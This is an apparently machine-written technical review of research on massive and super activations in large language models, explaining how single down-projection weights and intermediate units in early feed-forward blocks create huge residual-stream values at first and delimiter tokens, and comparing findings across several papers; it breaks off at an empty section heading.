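# Super activations in large language models: how they arise and how the residual stream carries them

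## The residual stream and the few very large values in it

A large language model predicts the next word in stages, called layers, and after each layer it holds a table of numbers that represents the text so far. Most of these numbers are smaller than 1, but in many models a few reach the hundreds or thousands. These large values appear after an early layer, sit in the same few columns of the table whatever the text, and stay nearly the same size until close to the end of the network. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) documented them across many models and named them massive activations. Later that year, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced one of them to a single parameter, which it called the super weight, and called the resulting value a super activation.

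The model depends on these few values. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, destroys its ability to predict text. They also make it harder to run models cheaply at low numerical precision. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* that a low-precision format often has to stretch its scale to cover the largest value, leaving few steps for the ordinary ones.

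### The hidden state and how layers update it

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table assigns each token a list of $d$ numbers. The lists for $T$ tokens form a table with $T$ rows and $d$ columns, called the hidden state. Each row belongs to a token, and each column is called a channel. An activation is one entry in the table, located by its token and channel. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so a ten-token sentence has about 41,000 activations. The model's 32 layers update them in turn.

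The update is an addition. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the table that layer $\ell$ receives, the layer computes some change $F_\ell$ from it and adds that change on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The first term on the right is the skip connection, which passes the input through unchanged. Each token's row is therefore a running sum of its embedding and everything the layers have added so far, called the residual stream. A large value that a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer adds roughly its negative.

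The function $F_\ell$ bundles two steps, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each makes its own addition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a paper with a different first author named Sun, write the two separately. With $H_i$ for the input to block $i$, their update is

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward. RMSNorm rescales each row to a fixed overall size. For a row $h$ it computes

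$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain, which the formula leaves out. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the row's mean. Doubling every number in a row leaves the result of RMSNorm unchanged.

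In this arrangement, called pre-norm, each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its raw size. Before the gain is applied, no entry of the copy can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B, but the stream has no comparable limit. This is why Sun and colleagues could find values above 15,000 in the larger LLaMA2-70B, even though that model normalizes the input to every block.

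**Attention.** The attention block is the only place where information moves from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized rows by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token, stacked as $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

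where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of each query and key. Row $t$ of $A$ holds the shares of attention that token $t$ gives to the other tokens, and the softmax makes these shares positive and makes them sum to 1. The causal mask $M$ is zero for the token itself and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after, so no token can draw on later text. It follows that the first token can attend only to itself. A last matrix combines the outputs $O$ of all the heads into the change that the block adds to the stream.

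**Feed-forward.** The feed-forward block treats each token's row on its own. In LLaMA-type models it has a form called SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all took up, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. With $\tilde h$ for the normalized row, the block computes

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

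Two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, each turn the row into a longer vector, typically three or four times as long. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is applied to every entry of the first vector. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (10 stays roughly 10) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−10 becomes about −0.0005). The operation $\odot$ then multiplies the result by the second vector, entry by entry. Where the first vector has a large positive entry before SiLU, the corresponding intermediate entry is close to the product of two dot products, each between the row and a different set of weights. If both dot products triple, their product grows ninefold.

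The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the long vector back to $d$ channels. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ sets how much intermediate unit $k$ contributes to channel $j$ of the stream. Yu and colleagues locate a super weight by its row and column. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight at [2533, 7890] carries intermediate unit 7890 into channel 2533.

### The first measurements

Sun and colleagues fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and looked at the hidden state at a middle layer, taken after the addition. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in each hidden state were far larger than the rest. They did the same with LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. The values below are magnitudes from one hidden state per model.

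| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median | Channels with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622.0 | 1,547.0 | 802.0 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264.0 | 781.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100.0 | 5,296.0 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. Values drop steeply below the largest. The tenth-largest is 45.7, the hundredth-largest is 10.6, and a value of 1.1 is enough to reach the top 1 percent.

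The four very large values in LLaMA2-7B appear in the same two channels at two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is 1.69 and the ratio of 802 to 477.3 is 1.68, as expected if each pair belongs to one token and the two channels rise together in a fixed proportion. LLaMA2-13B has only two such values because the effect occurs only at the first token in that model.

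Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. They call this definition loose, and it is for values near the threshold. In LLaMA2-7B the threshold is near 200, so the fourth-largest value qualifies and the fifth does not. In Mixtral it is near 300, almost exactly the size of the fifth-largest value, 302.8. These borderline cases matter little because the values studied in later work are several times the threshold.

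The models in that first survey date from 2024 or earlier. Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 text samples through 24 more recent checkpoints from eight model families and found that 20 of them pass the test. Their version is stricter. It sets a firm threshold of 1,000 for the ratio to the median, and it takes the median over the single token's row instead of the whole table. The peaks range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to about 696,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Of the four checkpoints that fail, three belong to the Qwen3.5 family and have comparatively small activations throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches 7,968, but the median at that token is also high, at 13.9, so the ratio is only about 574.

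The count of 20 may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B as passing, but the printed numbers give ratios of about 59 and 742, both below the threshold. Even if only 18 of the 24 checkpoints pass, massive activations would still be typical of recent open models, though not universal.

### Why these are not outlier features

Researchers knew of unusually large values in language models before 2024. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to run large models with 8-bit integers and found that the method failed once models reached about 6.7 billion parameters. They attributed this to certain channels with persistently large values, which they called outlier features. They defined an outlier feature as a channel that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of the layers and for at least 6 percent of the tokens. They chose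 6 because handling everything above it at higher precision stopped the loss in quality.

A massive activation is one cell of the table, while an outlier feature is a column with large values for many tokens at once. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values over all layers for a single 2,048-token sequence, all in six channels. LLaMA2-7B, which is about the same size, has at most four massive activations in a hidden state. A value of 7 can count toward an outlier feature but is far too small to be a massive activation.

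Sun and colleagues checked whether the channels with massive activations were also outlier features. They applied the 2022 definition of outlier features to the LLaMA2 models, with the added condition that a channel had to qualify on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them was a channel with massive activations.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. A channel that is huge at two tokens and ordinary everywhere else cannot meet a rule that requires large values at 6 percent of tokens, which is about 246 tokens in a sequence of 4,096. A channel could in principle meet both definitions if it held two enormous values and a few hundred moderately large ones. The measurement rules that out for these two models, because channels 1415 and 2533 are not consistently large away from the special tokens. The comparison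 covers only LLaMA2-7B and 13B, so the result may not hold for models such as Mixtral, where massive activations appear at more tokens.

### From massive activations to super activations

Sun and colleagues described where the large values sit and what happens when one changes them, but they did not identify which parameters create them. Yu and colleagues were studying which weights matter most to a model's performance. In Llama-7B, the 2023 predecessor of LLaMA2-7B, they found a single weight in an early down-projection whose removal made the model produce gibberish. This weight writes to the same channel as a massive activation that first appeared directly after it. To test whether the match was a coincidence, they set the weight to zero, and the activation shrank by 75 percent. They called such weights "super weights" and renamed the massive activations "super activations" to match.

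Yu and colleagues use "super activation" as if it meant the same thing as "massive activation", but their list of coordinates suggests a narrower meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, the one super weight they list writes to channel 2533, while Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in channel 1415. In LLaMA2-13B, the one listed writes to channel 4743 but not to 2100. Each model therefore has a second channel with massive activations but no listed super weight that writes to it. It would be cleaner to use "super activation" only for the massive activation in a channel that a super weight writes to, and "massive activation" for the whole class. Most later research still uses the older, broader term, including *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of the most recent papers on how the values arise.

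### How the papers number layers

The main papers count layers in three different ways, which makes their results look less consistent than they are. Yu and colleagues follow the Hugging Face software library, where the first layer has index 0. Sun and colleagues call the first layer 1 and refer to the hidden state that comes out of it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. The place where the massive activation enters the stream is then:

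| Model | Yu and colleagues (layer index, from 0) | Sun and colleagues (layer, from 1) | Sun, Canziani and colleagues (block, from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Layer $\ell$, counting from 1, has index $\ell - 1$ in the software. Its attention block is number $2\ell - 1$ and its feed-forward block is number $2\ell$. All three papers therefore identify the same feed-forward block in each model, although one group found it by deleting weights, another by inspecting hidden states and the third by measuring what each block adds.

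Llama-7B and LLaMA2-7B are different models that are easy to confuse. Yu and colleagues take most of their detailed measurements from the older Llama-7B, where the super weight is in the third layer (layer index 2), or block 6.

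## How a single weight creates a super activation

The down-projection that contains LLaMA2-7B's super weight has about 45 million weights. Each weight multiplies one input and adds the product to one channel. A single weight can therefore produce a super activation only if its input is already very large.

### One product that outweighs the rest

Let $X_{ik}$ be the value of intermediate unit $k$ at token $i$, and let $W_{jk}$ be the weight that carries unit $k$ into channel $j$. The feed-forward block adds this amount to channel $j$ at token $i$:

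$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

In LLaMA2-7B the sum has 11,008 terms. Most of them are small, and their signs differ, so they largely cancel. Yu and colleagues point out that if one input $X_{ik}$ and its weight $W_{jk}$ are both far above the rest, their product swamps the other terms:

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

A channel with only four inputs is enough to show the effect. The numbers here are invented.

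| Unit | Input $X$ | Weight $W$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.0 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

The products add up to 799.91. If the weight of unit 3 were zero, the sum would be −0.09. At another token, unit 3 might have the value 0.4 instead of 400. The same weight would then contribute 0.8, and the channel's value would be ordinary. The super activation appears only at the few tokens where unit 3 has a very large value.

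Yu and colleagues plot the actual values for Llama-7B but do not give the numbers. Their opening illustration shows the super weight as −1.9 and its neighbours as 0.1 or 0.2. Their plot of down-projection inputs has a spike at only one layer, on a scale that runs into the hundreds. If the illustration is accurate, the super weight is ten to twenty times larger in magnitude than its neighbours but does not quite double the size of its input, so most of the super activation's size is already present in the intermediate unit. The paper's introduction says the weight amplifies "inliers", which is hard to reconcile with either the plot or the derivation. The derivation requires both the weight and its input to be outliers.

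Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced the large values through the first three layers of Llama-3-8B. They used the BOS token, a fixed marker that some models place at the beginning of every text. The large values first appeared in the second layer's feed-forward block. They were already present in the block's intermediate vector before the down-projection, and in the block's output before it was added to the residual stream.

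### Finding the weight

Yu and colleagues use the formula to find super weights with a single prompt and no data set. They run the model once and record the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in every layer. A layer with a super weight shows a spike in both. The position of the input spike gives the unit $k$, the position of the output spike gives the channel $j$, and $W_{jk}$ is the super weight. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk greatly, though they give no numerical cut-off for stopping.

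In Llama-7B, both spikes occur at layer index 2. The input spike is in unit 7003 and the output spike is in channel 3968, so the super weight in the Hugging Face library is `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`. The caption of the paper's plot swaps the row and column, which could mislead anyone who repeats the search.

The search produced a directory of 21 super weights in nine models:

| Model | Unit read from (column) | Channel written to (row) | Layer index (from 0) |
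|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 7003 | 3968 | 2 |
| Llama-13B | 2278, 6939 | 2231 | 2 |
| Llama-30B | 12817, 17439 | 5633 | 3 |
| Llama-30B | 14386 | 5633 | 10 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7890 | 2533 | 1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 7678 | 4743 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7310 | 2070 | 1 |
| OLMo-1B | 1710, 8041 | 1764 | 1 |
| OLMo-7B | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 | 269 | 1, 2, 7, 24 (one unit per layer) |
| Phi-3-mini | 808 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2 |
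| Phi-3-mini | 2723 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 4 |

Within each model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to the same channel. When there are several, they read from different units, sometimes in different layers, and their outputs add together in that channel of the residual stream. One of the four super weights in OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, is at layer index 24, although Yu and colleagues state that super weights always lie in an early layer. Instruction fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat have theirs at the same coordinates as their base models.

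### What is left when the weight is zero

The search shows only that a large input and a large output coincide at a particular weight. The causal evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who set the Llama-7B weight to zero and found that the super activation dropped by 75 percent. If the formula described the whole sum, the drop would be close to 100 percent, so something else supplies the remaining quarter.

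A second large product in the same channel would be enough. Suppose the invented example had a fifth unit with the value 300 and the weight 0.9. The channel would then hold about 1,070, and zeroing the weight of unit 3 would leave about 270, a drop of 75 percent.

One real case in the directory is OLMo-1B, where two units feed channel 1764. *Superweight Surgery*, a blog post about damaging and repairing that model, reports the effect of setting only one of the two weights to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 17.4 to 2,884, a factor of about 166. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set both weights to zero, and perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663. The two measurements have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the second weight still supplies part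 of the activation when the first is gone.

Yu and colleagues do not identify the source of the remaining quarter in Llama-7B. A later layer is unlikely, because no other layer has a comparable spike in its down-projection input. A weaker unit in the same layer is more plausible, since Llama-13B has two units feeding one channel.

The remainder could also be in another channel. The plot behind the 75 percent figure tracks the largest value anywhere in each layer's output. Once channel 3968 has shrunk, the largest value may be in a different channel, in which case the super weight accounts for more than 75 percent of channel 3968's value. Printing the few largest products in the sum for channel 3968 would settle the question.

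### The channels missing from the directory

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two channels each of LLaMA2-7B (1415 and 2533) and LLaMA2-13B (2100 and 4743). The directory covers only 2533 and 4743.

The weight for channel 2533 contributes only to the sum for that channel, so setting it to zero does not change the block's output in channel 1415. At least one other weight, in row 1415, must produce the activation there. The repeated search could in principle have found that weight too. Yu and colleagues most likely did not find it because they stopped once the largest spike had gone, though they do not discuss this.

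Work by Mao and colleagues shows where the missing weight probably is. They looked at whole columns of the down-projection, each of which holds the weights that carry one intermediate unit into the stream, one weight per channel. In LLaMA2-7B they found two columns, 7890 and 10411, that each have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the block's actual output at the first token. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

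A match that close is possible only if both columns write to both channels. The two massive activations, which average about 2,557 and 1,507 in magnitude, dominate the output. A column that wrote to the larger channel but not the smaller one could reach a cosine of at most about 0.86, and one that wrote only to the smaller channel could reach about 0.51. Column 7890 must therefore have a substantial weight in row 1415 as well as the known one in row 2533, so the missing super weight is very likely at [1415, 7890]. Column 10411 must also contribute to both channels, so zeroing the single weight in the directory cannot remove everything the block writes to channel 2533 unless the two columns happen to oppose each other.

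The evidence for LLaMA2-13B is weaker. Oh and colleagues list 7678, the unit in the directory, and 8811 as the model's two largest intermediate units. Sun and colleagues found that the activations in the model's two channels vary from text to text by almost the same proportion, about 1 percent. We would expect this if the same unit drove both channels, but it does not prove that one does.

### One weight or a whole column

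When a single unit $k$ dominates at token $i$, the approximation holds for all channels at once:

$$Y_{i,:} \approx X_{ik}\, W_{:,k}$$

Here $W_{:,k}$ is column $k$, so the block's output is a scaled copy of that column. This explains why the two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B have the same ratio, about 1.7 to 1, at both tokens where they occur. The intermediate unit can take different values at the two tokens, but the ratio between two weights in a column stays the same. Adding a second column with nearly the same shape, such as column 10411, would barely change the ratio between the activations.

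Phi-3-mini has six super weights, the most of any model in the directory, but they are in just two columns, each of which writes to the same three channels. Llama-13B and OLMo-1B also have super weights in two columns, so Phi-3-mini is less unusual when counted by column.

Oh and colleagues start with the intermediate units. They rank the units by their size at the BOS token and call the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed the top few "massive weights". Despite the similar name, massive weights are on the input side of a unit, while a super weight is on the output side, in a different matrix. The top five units in Llama-3-8B have 40,960 massive weights, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

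Setting a unit's gate and up rows to zero makes $X_{ik}$ zero, which removes the unit's contribution to every channel. Setting only the super weight to zero removes the unit's contribution to one channel and leaves the other weights in its column unchanged.

The results agree well despite the different starting points. The largest units that Oh and colleagues report match the directory's columns for LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. In Llama-3-8B, which the directory does not cover, they find units 2427 and 198. Mao and colleagues use another method and find the same pair in a model that DeepSeek built on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They calculate from the weights how strongly each column responds to one particular input channel, then compare the strongest columns with the real output.

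Oh and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, setting every gate and up row in the layer to zero except those of the largest units. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping one unit was nearly enough to preserve accuracy. Models with 70 billion parameters or more needed about 30 units.

A model can have more than one dominant column. Mao and colleagues examined six models and found a single dominant column only in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where column 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared size of the coefficients in their formula. Four of the other models have two dominant columns, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has three. The dominant columns within each model have very similar shapes, so they reinforce the same few channels. In Mixtral-8x7B, each feed-forward block consists of eight separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each token. Oh and colleagues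 found that in the layer where the massive activations arise, the router gives nearly all its probability for the BOS token to one expert, so they looked for the massive weights in that expert alone.

On this evidence, massive activations are better attributed to the intermediate unit and its column than to a single weight. A super weight is the entry where such a column crosses the row of one strongly affected channel. Identifying it is still useful because removing it is the smallest change that eliminates most of a super activation, and Yu and colleagues were right that one number can have that effect. But the directory should not be taken as a complete list of the weights involved.

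### Do the same weights respond to every text?

Yu and colleagues located each weight with a single prompt, so a different prompt might have led them to a different weight. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in OLMo-1B by running 1,000 random samples of Wikipedia text through the model and recording the weights behind the largest spikes in the down-projection layers for each sample.

Nine positions appeared in all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent appeared in 63.3 percent, and 58 different positions appeared at least once. The list had settled by about the hundredth sample. (The paper's introduction gives the number of samples as 20, apparently left over from an earlier version.) Any cutoff above 63.3 percent would select the same nine positions.

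The paper's limitations section says that the consistency test ranked weights by magnitude, but that cannot be the full description. A weight's magnitude does not depend on the input text, so ranking by magnitude alone would have given the same list every time. Instead, 49 of the 58 positions appeared in only some of the lists.

The nine positions are not all super weights in the original sense. They are spread over layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, while the directory lists two super weights for OLMo-1B, both at layer index 1. Subramanian and colleagues did not set the nine to zero one at a time, so it is unknown how many the model depends on. The test shows that the largest spikes come from the same positions across a large sample of English encyclopedia text, in one small model. It does not show how large the spikes are, or whether code or other languages would give the same list.

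### Choosing weights by size instead

A result in the same paper seems to count against super weights in general. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five further models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every case, perplexity changed by less than 0.2 percent and accuracy on two question-answering tests changed by less than half a percentage point. In five other models, zeroing the coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues wrecked text prediction. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models.

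The dominance formula suggests a simpler explanation for the null result, which is that ranking weights by size leaves out their inputs. A weight contributes $X_{ik}W_{jk}$ to its channel, so a large $W_{jk}$ with a small $X_{ik}$ adds little. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but a weight of 1.2 with an input of 0.3 adds only 0.36. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. They removed 7,000 other large weights from Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight, and the model lost little accuracy.

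The experiment also changes both the model and the method of choosing coordinates, with spike-based coordinates for five models and size-based coordinates for five different ones. A null result in Llama-3.2-1B could mean that the model has no super weight or that the ranking missed it.

Other measurements favour the second reading for three of the five models. Mao and colleagues found one dominant column in Llama-3.2-1B and three in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Chen and colleagues had measured a peak activation of 7,968. The DeepSeek model with dominant columns 2427 and 198 is derived from Llama 3.1 8B. This evidence shows that the spikes the one-pass search looks for exist in these models. It doesn't prove that zeroing one well-chosen weight would break them, since several columns may contribute.

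In Gemma-2, by contrast, Oh and colleagues selected units by activation and saw almost no loss in performance when they zeroed them. Even removing the layer's entire gate and up matrices did no noticeable harm. The claim that some models do not depend on a super weight is therefore probably correct, but Oh and colleagues provide the better evidence for it. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that spike-based selection may catch weights that their ranking missed. Running that search on the same five models would be an easy way to check.

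On the other side of the comparison, the source of the coordinates for Llama-3-8B is also uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the three coordinates to Yu and colleagues, whose directory does not include that model. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a later online summary of the work, repeats the directory without adding Llama-3-8B. The coordinates may come from the code repository that accompanies Yu and colleagues' paper, which is where *Superweight Surgery* got its target in OLMo-1B, but this is unconfirmed. The weights at these coordinates do matter to the model, since setting all three to zero sent perplexity to infinity and reduced accuracy on four-choice questions to 25.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

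## Which tokens set it off

The weights behind a super activation are the same at every token, yet the intermediate unit that drives it is enormous at a few tokens and ordinary at the rest. Which tokens those are depends on the model. Sun and colleagues sorted the models they examined into three classes:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
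| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters (full stops, commas, line breaks) and some words with little meaning | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The first token appears in every class, and it hardly matters which word it is. In the last class, the extra tokens include "and", "from" and "of", as well as the digit "2", but only in some contexts, such as dates. In texts of 4,096 tokens, most of the tokens with massive activations in Mixtral were near the beginning.

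### A block that squares its input

A feed-forward block processes each token separately, so if a huge value appears only at the first token, that token's row must already differ from the others when it enters the block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out what the block responds to, using LLaMA2-7B as their main example.

Let $h$ be the normalized row of one token. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed intermediate unit $j$, and let $w_{kj}$ be the down-projection weight from unit $j$ to channel $k$. Written out for channel $k$, the SwiGLU formula is

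$$y_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j^\top h)\,(u_j^\top h)$$

The derivation assumes that SiLU barely changes the gate values at spike tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this on 1,024 sentences in the step-up block, their name for the early block that creates the massive activations. They compared the vector $W_{\text{gate}}h$ before and after SiLU, and at spike tokens its direction and length stayed nearly the same. If SiLU is close to the identity, it drops out of the formula and leaves a quadratic form, in which every term multiplies two entries of $h$:

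$$y_k \approx h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j u_j^\top$$

Transposing $U_k$ does not change the result, so the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ gives the same value. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_r$ of length 1, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_r$, and the form splits into a sum of squares:

$$h^\top S_k h = \sum_r \lambda_r\,(s_r^\top h)^2$$

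Unlike ordinary channels, those with massive activations (spike channels) have one eigenvalue $\lambda$ that is orders of magnitude larger than all the others. A spike channel therefore receives about $\lambda (s^\top h)^2$, where $s$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda$.

The derivation folds the learned gain of RMSNorm into the weight matrices, so every normalized row has length $\sqrt d$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the row and $s$, then $s^\top h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, and

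$$y_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the paper's derivation drops the square and reads $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, although the line before it is correct.

The square makes the block very selective. If $d = 4{,}096$ and a perfectly aligned row gives 2,500, roughly the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, then $\lambda$ is about 0.61. A row with a cosine of 0.9 gives about 2,025, but a row with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 25, compared with 250 without the square. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, which gives 0.6, an unremarkable activation.

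A single dominant unit explains why there is only one large eigenvalue. If unit $j$ supplies nearly the whole sum, the only nonzero eigenvalues of $S_k$ are

$$\tfrac12 w_{kj}\left(g_j^\top u_j \pm \lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert\right)$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the rows $g_j$ and $u_j$ are nearly parallel. One eigenvalue is therefore close to zero and the other is close to $w_{kj}\lVert g_j\rVert\lVert u_j\rVert$, so a single direction dominates. If the rows were perpendicular, the two eigenvalues would be equal and opposite, and no single direction would dominate.

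The super weight $w_{kj}$ is then only one of three factors in $\lambda$, along with the lengths of the gate and up rows. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rows are exceptionally long for unit 7890, which feeds the super weight in LLaMA2-7B. This fits the earlier finding that most of the activation's size is already present before the down-projection.

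Every channel that the unit feeds has the same $g_j$ and $u_j$, so the spike channels share a single direction $s$, called the trigger direction, and rise together. Only $w_{kj}$ differs between them, and its sign sets the sign of the activation. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do have opposite signs.

The quadratic form also gives the same value for $h$ and $-h$, but the real block does not. If $h$ points away from the trigger direction, the gate value $g_j^\top h$ is large and negative, SiLU brings it close to zero, and no spike appears.

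### Why the first token qualifies

Because the first token can attend only to itself, its share of its own attention is always 1, and queries and keys have no effect there. Neither does the position encoding in Llama models, which only rotates queries and keys. Each attention head passes on the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h^{(1)}) = \sum_{n} W_O^{(n)} W_V^{(n)} h^{(1)} = W_{VO}\,h^{(1)}$$

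Here $n$ indexes the heads, and $W_V^{(n)}$ and $W_O^{(n)}$ are head $n$'s value and output matrices. Later tokens get a blend of value vectors that changes with the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the fixed matrix steers first tokens toward the trigger direction in every prompt.

They put each token in the vocabularies of seven models at the first position and counted how many produced massive activations.

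| Model | Vocabulary | Spike when first | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.6% | 113 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.7% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.8% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.9% | 106 |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.9% | 112 |

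The same tokens rarely spike at later positions. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts that appear little in the training text. Their embeddings are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them.

A fixed matrix can send 30,000 different embeddings in the same direction only if they have something in common that the matrix responds to. These exceptions suggest that the embeddings acquire this common property in training.

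To test the role of self-attention, Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 in LLaMA2-7B from attending to any earlier token and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. The token became an attention sink, which is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. The test measured attention rather than the activation, but the two are closely linked in this model, since the first token becomes a sink at the same layer where its row suddenly grows.

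Li and colleagues attribute the effect to variance. Averaging over many tokens makes attention outputs more alike from one text to the next, and the first token escapes this averaging. But a feed-forward block works on a single row, so it cannot respond to variance across texts as such. Their other intervention suggests what it might respond to. They took the attention output $o$ of one token and pushed it away from the average value vector $\mu$ by a factor $c$:

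$$o' = \mu + c\,(o - \mu)$$

Pushing $o$ away from $\mu$ by a large enough factor $c$ turned the token into a sink, but multiplying $o$ itself by the same factor did not. Only the first changes the direction of $o$, so the result is consistent with a trigger that depends on direction.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, emphasize size more. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the length of the first attention block's output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at index 64. They explain the fall with a model in which each value vector has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging keeps the shared part but shrinks the individual parts because they point in different directions.

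The difference between 0.87 and 0.59 is too small to account for the spike, since their ratio is about 1.5 and squaring it gives only 2.2. Peng and colleagues' model also implies that the averaged outputs of later tokens lie closer to the shared direction than the first token's output does, so the shared part cannot be what distinguishes the first token. But they also found that, whatever the input, the first token's row points in nearly the same direction after two layers, as the trigger account predicts.

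*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of the marking in LLaMA2-7B. In the first layer, each token's query and key are nearly perpendicular, so heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can only attend to itself, so its attention output contains its own value vector, whereas a later token's output contains those of other tokens. This difference lets a single gate unit in the first feed-forward block, unit 912, distinguish first tokens from later ones perfectly.

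### Repeated words and other exceptions

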